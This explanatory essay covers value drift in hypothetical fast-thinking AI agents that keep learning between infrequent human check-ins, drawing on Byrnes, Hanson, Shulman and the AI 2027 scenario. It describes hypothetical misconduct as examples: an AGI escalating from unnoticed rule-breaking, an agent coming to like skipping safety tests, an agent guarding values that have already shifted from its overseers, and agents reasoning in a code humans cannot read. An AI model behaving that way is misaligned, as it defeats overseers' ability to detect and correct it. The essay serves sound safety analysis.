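# Value drift in fast-thinking AI agents between human check-ins

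## The problem of a fast mind and slow reviewers

Value drift is a change in what an agent cares about that its overseers, or its own earlier self if well informed, would not accept. It happens to people and could happen to machines. It would pose an unusual supervision problem in an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that keeps learning while it works and thinks hundreds of times faster than its overseers. Nobody has built such an agent. Its overseers could examine it only now and then, and it might think and learn a great deal between examinations.

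Suppose reviewers question a fast-thinking agent on a Monday, examine its conduct, find its values sound and approve it for another week. By the next Monday, the agent has lived ten years of subjective time, which is the time a human would need for the same amount of thinking and experience. Ten years is about 520 weeks, so the agent's speed-up factor (subjective time divided by calendar time) is about 520. The reviewers' approval applies to the agent as it was ten subjective years ago. Like a job interview from ten years ago, it is weak evidence of what the agent is like now.

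The Monday review is a check-in, when humans examine an agent's values and decide whether to let it continue, change it or stop it. Recording what the agent does doesn't count as a check-in unless someone uses the record to make that decision.

Goal drift, the departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned goal, is narrower than value drift and easier to measure. If a firm tells an agent to cut warehouse costs and some months later the agent spends its effort on faster deliveries, an observer can score the departure without any theory of what the agent cares about. Either kind of drift can occur without the other. An agent may stray from its task because it has lost track of an instruction, even though its values have not changed. An agent whose values have changed may also keep doing its assigned work faithfully until a situation arises in which the change affects its behaviour.

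### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for worrying about the Monday agent has four premises and a conclusion. In the premises, "reflection" means an agent's thinking about its own values, including attempts to make them consistent.

1. Human values change with experience and reflection.
2. An agent that learns and forms desires in a humanlike way would share this trait.
3. Such an agent could go through experience and reflection hundreds of times faster than its reviewers.
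4. How far its values move between two check-ins depends on subjective time, and hardly at all on calendar time.
5. Therefore a calendar schedule of check-ins that suits a person may be far too sparse for the agent.

Hardly anyone would deny premise 1 in this loose form. But the conclusion depends on how fast human values change, which is much less settled. If they barely change in ten years, a weekly check-in is fine. Change also isn't necessarily drift. Someone who cares less about status at forty than at twenty-five, and more about their children, has changed in a way their younger self might well have endorsed. So the premises give a reason to expect change between check-ins, but calling any of that change drift requires a further judgement.

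Premise 2 is open to more serious dispute. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes two ways that learning might affect the goals of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An AGI has to keep learning facts and rules of thumb to pursue any goal. Its designers might manage to keep the goal separate from the rest of its thinking, for example as an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), in which case learning would not change the goal. Humans, the only general intelligence available for study, seem to work differently. Their values look like a loose combination of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AGI's values are like that, new experiences could occasionally shift them. Premise 2 is therefore almost true by construction for an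 agent that copies the human arrangement. It is unclear whether anyone will build that arrangement, or build an agent with a separate goal, or find that keeping the goal separate doesn't work.

An agent with humanlike values might also protect them itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, leans towards this view. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) expects that an AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that are important to it. The paper includes a dialogue in which a pessimist points to human culture, which has drifted along local incentives with barely any forethought. An optimist replies that no one is in charge of culture, whereas a single powerful AGI can plan. The optimist seems right about changes that the agent foresees and dislikes. The argument is less reassuring about changes that the agent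 experiences as learning. And if the agent's values have already shifted before the next check-in, the agent will use its foresight to protect the shifted values.

Premise 3 is a conjecture about future hardware and software. The factor of 520 is an assumption for the example, and the estimates behind such numbers vary widely.

Premise 4 is a substantive claim, though it is easy to overlook because it sounds like a matter of definition. The agent speeds up, but the world does not. A colleague who takes one minute to answer a message keeps the agent waiting for the equivalent of nearly nine hours, and marriages, bereavements, wars and elections happen no more often than before. An agent that lives ten years in a week may therefore spend most of them thinking, reading and working with software, and it is fair to doubt whether such years would change it as much as ten ordinary years change a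 person. But Byrnes thinks that rigorous armchair thinking about subjects such as philosophy can severely shift the basic concepts with which an agent divides up the world, even without any new events. He also cautions that human social instincts have only ever operated in a human body, within a human culture and at human speed, so the same instincts in an AGI might lead to different behaviour. This weakens any confident claim that the agent will drift as people do, or that it will drift no more than they do.

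If all four premises hold, the reviewers would have to check in about every seventeen hours to give the agent the equivalent of one review a year, which is what many employees get.

### Brain-like AGI and today's language models

Byrnes has worked out in some detail what "humanlike" could mean for a machine. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a hypothetical general AI that learns and forms desires by methods similar to those of the human brain. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introductory series last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out producing more or less random outputs and learns everything within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is specified by the genome and, among other things, sends reward signals to the learning part. These built-in signals make up the reward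 function, which marks outcomes or thoughts as good or bad and from which the brain learns its desires. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human brainstem might reward high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the fall, so humans and squirrels end up with very different desires despite having broadly similar learning systems. A brain-like AGI's source code would have a slot for a reward function, and the programmers could put whatever they liked in it.

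The gap between an agent's reward function and its desires matters most for value drift. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives, which belong to the reward function, from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which emerge from a complicated interplay between those drives and everything the brain has learned. Programmers could lock the reward function and verify every morning that it had not changed, but the agent's goals could still shift because what it has learned keeps changing for as long as it runs. A check-in that inspected only the reward function would miss this shift.

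All of this rests on a contested picture of the brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a post announcing the revised series, Byrnes lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who would probably accept most of it. He expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to disagree strongly, since they believe the cortex has innate modules. He also suggests that brain-like AGI might arrive in 5 to 25 years, though it could be earlier or later than that.

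Developers set the weights of today's language models, their very many adjustable values, during training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers first train a model on text and then often adjust it further with human feedback, but they do this in large blocks before releasing it. Telling the model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights, whereas the synapses of a human brain keep changing while the brain is in use. A user can still teach a model something by putting it into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, but *Ways LLMs do and don't seem like the human brain* points out that this kind of learning is transient.

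Suppose the Monday agent were an ordinary language model running at 520 times human speed. By the next Monday, it might have a long history in its context window and a large store of notes, which could shift its behaviour somewhat away from its goal. Its weights would be unchanged, so the reviewers could restore the system they approved by clearing the context and the notes, though they would lose anything useful in the notes. A brain-like AGI would have absorbed the week's experience into the same system that holds its skills and knowledge, so the reviewers could not clear that experience separately.

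Byrnes considers language models and reinforcement-learning agents (systems that learn from reward, as a brain-like AGI would) to be profoundly different classes of algorithm, because language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text. He warns against extrapolating from one to the other. He may overstate the divide, since training on human feedback is a form of reinforcement learning, and a language model whose weights updated while it worked would fall somewhere between the two classes. But his warning applies in both directions, though people tend to remember only one. Stability in a language model over a long task is weak evidence that a brain-like AGI would be stable, and the same is true of drift.

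### Where the idea comes from

The worry predates language models and began with software copies of people. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that engineers would learn to model human brains in software before they could build human-level AI. Cheap copying would then make Darwinian evolution of values a strong force again, because the copies most willing to work for low wages would multiply. The population's values could change this way even if no individual mind changed its own.

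The essay led to a long mailing-list exchange between Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Nearly all of it is about wages, regulation and redistribution, although later writing cites it as a source for the worry about drift. In the one relevant remark, Hanson said he leaned towards thinking that copies of the same person would diverge quickly enough that one should mostly treat them separately. Hughes agreed, with the reservation that tightly networked copies might never develop separate identities. Neither asked what the divergence would do to the copies' values, or how an overseer might notice it.

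Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software models that reliably mimic a particular human brain and that their owners could copy freely and run at increased speeds. An employer who wanted emulations with trustworthy motives could put them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations and observe their software directly. Such a check-in would be far more thorough than any that human employees undergo. Shulman saw that the assurance it gave would not last, since copies might change their values afterwards as their experiences differed, so he proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from a saved state. He discusses speed mainly for its economic effects, but it also implies that this limited time would have to be short by the calendar, because a fast emulation accumulates experience quickly.

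Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman asked whether an institution staffed by AGI could stay loyal to one set of values for millions or even trillions of years. Digital error correction could preserve a description of those values almost perfectly, but the agents acting on the description would still have to learn, and so might drift. After considering possible countermeasures, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. This is the most optimistic judgement in the literature considered here, but it concerns what would be feasible for a well-resourced institution, some time after the arrival of AGI, with a better understanding of AI systems than anyone has now. A team that reviews its agents once a week today does not meet those conditions.

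In his 2026 notes, Byrnes named the problem the "value drift dilemma". An agent becomes brittle if its present values are locked in, but if they are left open, nobody can say what it will want later. In the post on his revised series, Byrnes questions people who expect interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained system) to make a brain-like AGI safe. Such an AGI would keep learning and changing as it ran, so he asks whether its developers would have to keep pausing it to analyse its beliefs and desires afresh. He also asks whether a more careless competitor that let its own AGI run at full speed would then overtake them. The same questions apply to any other method of examination that takes the reviewers longer than it takes the agent to change.

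### What there is to go on

Nobody can observe the Monday agent, so the evidence is indirect and varies in quality. Calculating how much experience fits into a week is mostly arithmetic, but it depends on an estimate of the agent's speed. Neuroscience and reinforcement learning theory give reasons to expect change in a mind that keeps learning, though these are still arguments. The measurements of how large the change might be come from people, who live at normal speed and mostly in company. Researchers can repeat experiments on existing language-model agents under controlled conditions, but these experiments measure goal drift in systems whose weights usually stay fixed.

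Whether a change in an agent counts as drift or learning depends partly on what its overseers, or the earlier agent, would accept if well informed, so more data alone will not settle the question. Mathematics can help choose the interval between check-ins, but the answer will be no better than the assumed rate of drift and the assumed chance that an examination detects it. For a brain-like AGI, ways of limiting learning or reflection between check-ins exist only as designs on paper. Saving and restoring the agent's state has the firmest engineering behind it, because copying software exactly is routine, but deciding which saved version to restore is harder.

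## How much experience fits between two check-ins

The conversion from calendar time takes one line:

subjective interval = speed-up factor × calendar interval

If an agent's speed varies, reviewers can apply the formula to each stretch and add up the results. An agent that runs at 1,000 times human speed for three days and at 100 times for four days has 3,400 days of experience, a little over nine years.

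| Speed-up factor | Hourly check-in | Daily check-in | Weekly check-in | Monthly check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 50 | 2 days | 7 weeks | just under 1 year | 4 years |
| 520 | 3 weeks | 17 months | 10 years | 43 years |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 19 years | 83 years |

The factor in the formula is an average over the whole interval, so it can differ from the agent's speed while it is busy. An agent may sit idle for part of the week, but it needs no sleep, whereas people are awake for only about two-thirds of their lives. An agent thinking nonstop at about 350 times human speed would therefore fit ten years of human experience into a week. Published estimates mostly concern raw thinking speed and leave out this correction, which is small compared with their other uncertainties.

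### Where the speed estimates come from

The most specific figure comes from AI 2027 (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own AI research. In the scenario's September 2027, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, so a year passes inside the group every week (50 weeks is just short of a year). The figure of 50 is less certain than the arithmetic, because it depends on how fast humans are assumed to think. A chart in the scenario puts human thinking at ten words a second, which would put Agent-4 at about 500. Ordinary speech runs at two or three words a second, and measured against that, Agent-4 would be about 200 times as fast as a person.

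AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement on the company's computing power, gives a lower speed, an average of 360 tokens a second for the third quarter of 2027. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is at most 36 times the scenario's human pace. The forecasters also "naively speculate" that the average through 2027 would be around 20 times human speed. At that speed, a weekly check-in would come every four and a half months of subjective time.

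The same forecast shows that running each copy of an agent faster reduces total output. Suppose OpenBrain has 1,000 of the specialised chips that the forecasters expect it to use, and a model with ten trillion parameters. It could put one instance of the model on each chip and have each instance serve 440 copies of the agent, the most that the chip's memory allows. That makes 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second. Or it could spread each instance over ten chips and serve only ten copies with it, which makes 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total output falls to about a fifteenth. Spreading the model much further would cause delays as the chips passed data to each other. Even 1,350 tokens a second is at most 135 times human pace, and the Monday agent would need about four times that.

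The scenario's highest figure is 200, for a later system called Agent-5. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland simply suppose this average and calculate that six months would then contain 100 years of history. Lifland said of the general approach in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that it is worth working through specific hypotheses even if a particular one is unlikely. Both the 50 and the 200 seem best read as hypotheses of this kind.

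In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines a different kind of machine, brain-like AGIs that spend a day reading up on cryptocurrency, and equates that day with "months or years of subjective time". Two months in a day is a factor of about 60, and two years is about 730, so the Monday agent's factor of 520 falls within the range, though Byrnes doesn't derive the range from any hardware. He also guesses that developers could train such an AGI from scratch to adult level in a couple of weeks. Twenty years of growing up in two weeks would be ten years a week, the same rate as the Monday agent's. But he expects much of that gain to come from running the training in parallel, so a single train of thought wouldn't necessarily be 520 times as fast as a person's.

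Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", most of which run much faster than humans. A kilo-em, for example, runs at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. If so, ten years of an em's work would cost about the same whether it took a decade or a week, and an employer in a hurry would choose the week. This is a much better bargain than OpenBrain gets. But Hanson's range of speeds rests on very rough cost estimates. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, he estimates the speed of the slowest ems from the ratio of computing costs to memory costs, and gets an answer anywhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

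Hanson's figures also don't apply directly to brain-like AGI. Byrnes insists in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that brain-like AGI is not whole brain emulation. It needn't simulate neurons, so its hardware costs could be quite different.

People sometimes get far larger factors by comparing chips with neurons, but *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls this argument sloppy because it neglects how models run on chips. A chip may tick a billion times a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times, which suggests a factor in the millions. But a model needs a long series of steps to produce each token. A chip that ticked a billion times a second and produced 1,350 tokens in that second would spend about 740,000 ticks on each one.

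A factor of 520 is thus higher than any speedup in AI 2027, compatible with Byrnes's guess, and unremarkable for an em. All of these figures are forecasts or guesses, so reviewers who have a real agent would do better to time it against skilled people on the same thinking tasks.

### What slows a fast agent down

Thinking faster doesn't make experiments finish sooner. In *AI 2027*, the huge workforce of Agent-4 copies speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times, because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run all the experiments the copies could use. Even so, research inside a data centre is a favourable case. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that it avoids regulation and most physical bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build factories. An agent running drug trials would spend far more of its time waiting.

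Other machines can also be too slow if they are far away. According to *The Age of Em*, ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality when signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. A person reacts in about a fifth of a second, which is equivalent to about 0.4 milliseconds for the Monday agent. In that time, light can travel to a point less than 60 km away and back. A signal from London to New York and back takes roughly 70 milliseconds, equivalent to a 36-second pause for the agent.

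Waiting limits how much work the agent finishes, but not necessarily how much it experiences, so it may not reduce drift. A job might take a person 36 hours of thinking and 4 hours of waiting for an experiment. The Monday agent does the thinking in about four minutes but still waits four hours, so it finishes in about a tenth of the person's time. If its operators suspend it while it waits, almost no subjective time passes. If they leave it running, it has 2,080 subjective hours, nearly three months, to think about something else. Reviewers who estimated the agent's experience from its finished work would miss those three months.

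### Which clock to use

Even an accurate figure for subjective time may be the wrong measure. Reviewers want one that rises quickly when an agent's values are likely to change and slowly when they aren't. They could count elapsed subjective time, tokens, learning updates or new experiences, but each option is supported only by arguments, not data.

Subjective time is the only one of the four that reviewers can calculate before the week begins. Token counts are easy to automate, but for a language model they measure nearly the same thing in different units. At ten words a second, ten years of uninterrupted human thought comes to about 3.1 billion words. The two measures diverge when an agent thinks without words. Agent-4 reasons partly in "neuralese", an internal code that humans can't read, and a brain-like AGI might produce no tokens at all.

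Learning updates, which are changes to an agent's weights, seem closer to the cause of drift than word count is. An ordinary language model could produce all 3.1 billion words without a single update. But even for an agent that keeps learning, the number of updates is a crude measure, because a million tiny updates to its typing skills may matter less than a handful of changes to its goals.

Novelty is how much of what the agent encounters is new to it. Reviewers could estimate it from how badly the agent predicted what came next. In many learning algorithms, larger prediction errors also lead to larger updates, so novelty and learning should often rise and fall together.

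Suppose two copies of the Monday agent leave the same check-in. One spends the week matching invoices to orders, and the other studies moral philosophy. By the following Monday, both have lived ten years. If 1% of what the invoice agent met was new to it, compared with half for the philosopher (these numbers are invented), the invoice agent has had about five weeks of new experience and the philosopher five years. The philosopher has also spent that time on concepts that express its own values, such as harm and consent. Overseers who approved both agents for the same period because both would live ten years would probably be checking the first too often or the second too rarely.

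The invoice agent isn't necessarily safe, however. AI 2027 includes a speculative account of how repetition could change a model's goals during training. The model at first acquires resources to be more helpful. Working through that reason every time takes computation, so the model gradually stops doing it and ends up seeking resources for their own sake. An agent that had closed ten million invoices might similarly come to value closing invoices for its own sake. And the philosopher might read for ten years and become more attached to its original views, as some people do.

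High novelty is a stronger sign of value drift than low novelty is of stability. Reviewers could use subjective time to set the initial schedule, then bring a check-in forward when an agent encounters a lot that is new or that bears on its values. They should be more reluctant to postpone one because the work looks dull.

### Parallel copies and shared memory

OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 together accumulate nearly 290,000 years of experience in a week, but no single copy accumulates more than about a year. The amount per copy matters because an agent's later changes build on its earlier ones. The Monday agent gets ten years of experience, the same total as 520 copies that run at human speed for one week. If each week of experience moved an agent's values one step in the same direction, the Monday agent would end up 520 steps from where it started, and each copy would end up one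 step away. If the steps went in random directions, the Monday agent would typically end up about 23 steps away (the square root of 520), still much further than any one copy.

Using many copies creates more opportunities for something unusual to happen. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong during a week-long run, the chance of at least one bad case among 520 copies would be about 41%. Reviewers who examined a single typical copy would probably miss it.

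Experience can also accumulate across short-lived copies. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that exist only for a short task. Shulman describes how an employer whose task requires new knowledge could let one copy learn it, save a snapshot (a record of the agent at that moment), and make the next copies from there. Each worker would still be short-lived, but the experience stored in the snapshots would grow with each round of learning that the employer kept.

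Pooling what the copies learn removes most of the difference between parallel copies and one long life. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists merging the weight updates of clones among the ways an AGI could improve on the human brain. Suppose the 520 human-speed copies merge their updates every hour. After a week, each copy has learned from ten years of experience, although it has lived through only one week. Each has then received about as many learning updates as the Monday agent. But a copy can't build on another's discoveries until the next merge, and there are only 168 merges in the week, so a long chain of philosophical argument would advance more slowly among the copies than in one fast mind.

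Sharing written records is a weaker form of pooling. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* compares it to a middle schooler reading the raw lab notebooks of a million graduate students, which nobody would expect to produce a great scientist. Someone first has to turn the notes into papers, reviews and textbooks. But fast copies could do that work too, and ideas can spread through a group without merging weights. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in their footnotes that the Agent-4 collective "experiences" about a decade of history in two months, long enough for new ideas to spread, mutate and evolve. In the scenario, operators can erase the memory of any copy of Agent-3, Agent-4's predecessor, but erasing one copy's memory would do little about an idea that thousands of other copies already held.

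Reviewers should therefore apply the conversion formula to whatever carries values forward the longest. If the copies are isolated, that is the individual copy, which gains about a year of experience in a week when it runs at 50 times human speed. If the copies share a memory, it is the memory, even if operators replace every copy each hour.

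## Why values change in a mind that keeps learning and reflecting

An agent's values would stay the same through ten years of thinking if nothing in the agent turned experience into new wants. People have a mechanism that does this, and a brain-like AGI would too.

### How a new desire forms

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two learning processes that run throughout a person's life. One updates beliefs. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala knows something new but wants the same things as before. The other updates desires, and it learns from the reward function. Someone who finds a new activity very pleasant will want to do it again. This process can also remove desires, as when a depressed person stops enjoying old pleasures and then stops wanting them.

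A new belief can still change what someone does. A person who learns that a restaurant has closed will stop going there, even though they like its food as much as ever.

Byrnes thinks desire updating works by temporal difference learning or something similar. This is a standard method in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the learner's estimate of how good something is whenever events turn out better or worse than the estimate. A simple version of the rule is:

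new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of what comes next − old value)

Suppose an agent writes software, and its reward function gives it one point whenever a program passes its tests. The agent initially assigns a value of zero to reusing old code. It then happens to reuse some, and the program passes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of reusing old code rises to 0.1. After ten such successes it is about 0.65, and after fifty it is almost 1. The agent now rates plans that reuse old code highly before it has worked out whether they will succeed.

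Then the agent starts searching an archive for old code before each job. The reward function gives no points for searching, but searching leads to reusing code, which the agent has come to value, so the value of searching rises too. If the agent valued reusing code at 0.65, the first search would raise the value of searching by 0.065. With enough repetition, the agent will want to search archives, although its programmers never asked for that.

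At one program a day, a person would need ten days to reach 0.65. The Monday agent would need less than half an hour if the tests ran fast enough. But the same rule would weaken the desire if reused code began to fail, so a fast agent would also unlearn it faster.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a reward. In *The technical alignment problem*, another chapter of his introductory series, Byrnes imagines that a woman called Tessa punches him in the stomach. If he mistook her for her identical twin, Jessa, he would afterwards be nervous around Jessa instead of Tessa. He calls this a failure of credit assignment, the process that attaches a reward or punishment to a particular thought. Similarly, if an agent skips a safety test and its project succeeds anyway, the agent might come to like skipping safety tests.

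Mistakes like this could push an agent's desires in any direction. Byrnes also expects a steady push in one direction, because desire updating makes desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its loopholes. For example, a Tetris-playing AI learned to survive forever by pausing the game. In a more worrying hypothetical case, an AGI in a laboratory loses reward only when its developers catch it breaking a rule. It gets what it wants by breaking minor rules unnoticed, so it grows fonder of doing this and gradually moves on to worse things, even though its learning process is working correctly throughout. A fast agent would drift further in this way before the next check-in.

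Old values can also lose influence without changing. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, warns that lifelong learning could erase an AGI's "factory settings" for good behaviour, either by deliberate choice or by dilution. Suppose honesty is one of ten equally strong desires when an agent starts work, and the agent then acquires ninety more of the same strength. Honesty falls from a tenth of the total to a hundredth. The agent dislikes lying as much as before, but it now has many more desires that might outweigh that dislike.

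### Four ways for goals to change

Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), distinguish four ways in which an agent's effective goals could change:

- Motivation drift is a change in what the agent wants, as when a person learns to like mushrooms.
- Representation drift is a change in how the agent interprets the world, which affects how it applies its goals. Someone who values pets might decide that cows count as pets and start protecting cows.
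- Motivation hacking means that the agent deliberately edits its own motivations, usually to make them easier to satisfy.
- Representation hacking means that the agent deliberately alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate some rather than go to the trouble of keeping real ones.

The software agent underwent motivation drift, in which things that reliably predict reward become rewarding themselves. This helps people learn to pursue money, but it also leads them to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. An obvious fix is to hardwire an agent's goals and make it work out each time whether an action would serve them. The software agent would then reuse old code only when it expected the tests to pass.

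Herd and colleagues argue that solving this with a hardwired goal makes representation drift worse. The goal has to refer to something in the agent's picture of the world, and that picture keeps changing as the agent learns. They borrow the example of an agent built to maximise diamonds. Four bonded carbon atoms make a fairly simple pattern, but the agent might misapply even this definition once it learns about quarks. Human happiness is much harder to define. An agent might begin by making people happy in conventional ways, then decide that forcibly giving them heroin would work better.

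People seem to be partly protected from value drift because their motivations are only loosely tied to their original reasons. A Christian who helps the poor in order to reach heaven may lose their faith and still help the poor. Herd and colleagues think this happens because helping has become rewarding in itself. Under the simple update rule, though, a desire that no longer led to any reward would fade, so the former believer presumably gets something else from helping, such as gratitude. An agent that worked mostly alone might have fewer of these substitute rewards.

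To explain motivation hacking, Herd and colleagues ask readers to imagine an implant that would keep them in ecstasy, pausing only long enough for them to look after their bodies. Someone who judged the offer by their present goals would refuse, because the implant would make them stop caring about those goals, while someone who wanted the largest total of future reward would accept. An agent should therefore be safe from motivation hacking if it predicts how each action would affect the world and judges the result by its present goals.

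Herd and colleagues aren't entirely convinced. Predicting the consequences of every line of thought would take an enormous amount of computation, so a practical agent would probably use learned snap judgements to steer much of its thinking, and one of those might be a general liking for new pleasures. They suggest a hybrid, in which snap judgements guide the agent's thoughts but it must make a full prediction before it acts, for instance by modifying itself. This requirement wouldn't cover every change if Byrnes is right that an AGI could also change its desires just by thinking the right thoughts at the right moments, so that rewards attached to different things.

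### Making values consistent

An agent can also change its values by reflecting on them, even without new experiences. Suppose someone prefers a quiet job to a well-paid one, a well-paid job to an interesting one, and an interesting job to a quiet one. These preferences form a circle, so they can't rank the three jobs. Reversing any one of them would produce a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different job at the top. Two copies of an agent that started with the same circle could therefore end up with different priorities because they happened to question different preferences first.

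An agent may also have desires about its own desires. Byrnes considers an AGI that wants to obey the law but dislikes wanting to. It has a motive to get rid of its respect for the law, much as a smoker may want to be rid of the craving for cigarettes. Conversely, an AGI that doesn't care about the law but wishes it did would have a motive to make itself care, and its overseers would be glad to let it.

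Byrnes doesn't expect such conflicts by default. An agent that wants to obey the law can see that keeping this desire will lead it to obey, so it will probably approve of the desire. But people have these conflicts all the time, and he thinks the cause is almost always pride or shame about how others see them. In his own research, he hopes to use something like human pride to make an AGI honest, but the same pride might give the AGI reasons to rewrite its other values.

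Reasoning can also create desires gradually. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Very few people before the eighteenth century had moral intuitions like this. Some people now feel them strongly, and the commenter thinks this is because long exposure to the ideas changed their desires as well as their beliefs. If so, beliefs and desires are less separate than the Kampala example suggests. An agent that spent ten subjective years on moral philosophy would have plenty of time for its conclusions to become desires.

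### When the concepts behind a goal change

Representation drift can be gradual, but sometimes an agent has to replace the basic concepts in part of its world model. Alignment researchers call this an ontological crisis. Byrnes describes an AGI whose goal is to do what its programmer wants. At first, it thinks the programmer has one consistent set of wishes, so the goal is clear. Then it learns more psychology and discovers that the programmer's wishes contradict each other and vary with the situation. The AGI may still have the same goal, but it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to.

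An ontological crisis can come without warning. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, while people trust it with more and more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book and converts to panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind, and it no longer values human lives above the lives of rocks. If reviewers approved the Monday agent at 9 a.m. on Monday, it would reach the end of its seventh subjective year early on Saturday. The reviewers might have examined it very carefully on Monday and found no problem, because its values had not yet changed.

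Losing one's religion may be too mild a comparison for the changes in worldview that an AI could go through as it learns. People who lose their religion can stay much the same in other ways, but their picture of the world may not have changed much. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai, who pointed out that a world of people and matter is not very different from a world of gods, people and matter. Someone who came to think of the world as nothing but microscopic particles would have to rethink much more of what they value.

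People may also find it easier than an AGI would to apply old values to new situations. Byrnes thinks that when people wonder whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it, in effect consulting their own reward function. An AGI that had learned to desire human flourishing, but had no humanlike reward function, could rely only on what it associated with the phrase. In a new situation, those associations might conflict. Even now, it's hard to say whether talking an unhappy fundamentalist out of their religion would help them. Byrnes doesn't claim to know what the AGI would do with a much stranger case. It might pick a side almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

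The same commenter objects that advanced language models can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral situations, using intuitions they acquired in training. Byrnes's post anticipates this in a footnote. Science fiction is full of strange scenarios and people's reactions to them, so a model trained on internet text has seen plenty of both. A real test would require a world as unfamiliar to the model as today's would be to an ancient Egyptian. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle, because any scenario a tester can think of probably resembles something already written.

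### Byrnes's two dilemmas

Byrnes describes two related dilemmas in his 2026 notes, one of which he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose people keep labelling examples of honest and dishonest conduct, and an AGI's gut feelings about honesty follow the labels. If the AGI never stops learning from the labels, it will eventually face situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them. For instance, it might become so persuasive that people label its falsehoods honest, and it would then learn to feel good about telling them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone pursues the measure itself.

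The alternative is to stop the AGI from learning from the labels after a while. But its beliefs will keep changing, so its old feelings will gradually stop meaning what they used to. For example, an AGI that learned about honesty from human conversation might later communicate with its copies by sharing memories directly. Its feelings about honesty may not tell it whether leaving out a memory counts as lying, because that question never came up in the examples it learned from.

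The other is the value drift dilemma, which Byrnes illustrates with the value that torture is bad. Leaving that value open to change makes the AGI's later wants unpredictable, while locking it in makes the AGI brittle and may also prevent moral growth. Even a permanent ban on torture could turn out to be regrettable, because its effect would depend on what the AGI counted as torture years later, which might include ordinary surgery or leave out something dreadful.

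Byrnes finds all of these options unacceptable. He says this led him to reject one plan after another, and he began to feel that no good solution existed. He now considers that a mistake, since humanity's own future involves the same dilemmas and would even if AGI were impossible. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the AGI keep updating its reactions and leave its values open, as happens with people. Developers could also block some desire updates and allow others, but they would face the same choice between risks for each kind of update.

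Leaving an AGI's values open because human values are open seems riskier when the AGI is fast. A society's values usually take decades to change, so people who object have time to argue, vote or organise. The Monday agent's values might change comparably in a few weeks. Byrnes hopes to postpone some of the trouble by setting an AGI to work on the alignment problem before it deploys any radical technology, but this would do little about changes that come from thinking alone.

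### Long gaps between human contacts

The Monday agent could also go for years of subjective time without meaningful human company. This may matter because Byrnes wants to give AGI something like two human social drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes people feel good when a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes them feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them. His notes include an argument between a pessimist and an optimist about whether the good behaviour these drives produce in people would last in an extremely powerful AGI.

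When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that this picture comes to mind only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible, whereas a powerful enough AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever uncover. The pessimist also believes that staying decent requires real experiences, such as winning approval or getting caught, because people's behavior deteriorates when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others.

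The optimist answers that people also care about how they would look to someone who isn't there, such as Jesus or even a cartoon character, from whom they can't expect a reward. Power doesn't always corrupt, either. Lee Kuan Yew had a great deal of power as Singapore's leader for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. And if people do need occasional contact to stay decent, the cause may be some setting in the brain that engineers could change in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this and thinks the need follows from the visceral reaction updating dilemma, but the two leave that question open. Byrnes concludes that some motives for good behaviour can survive extreme imbalances of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

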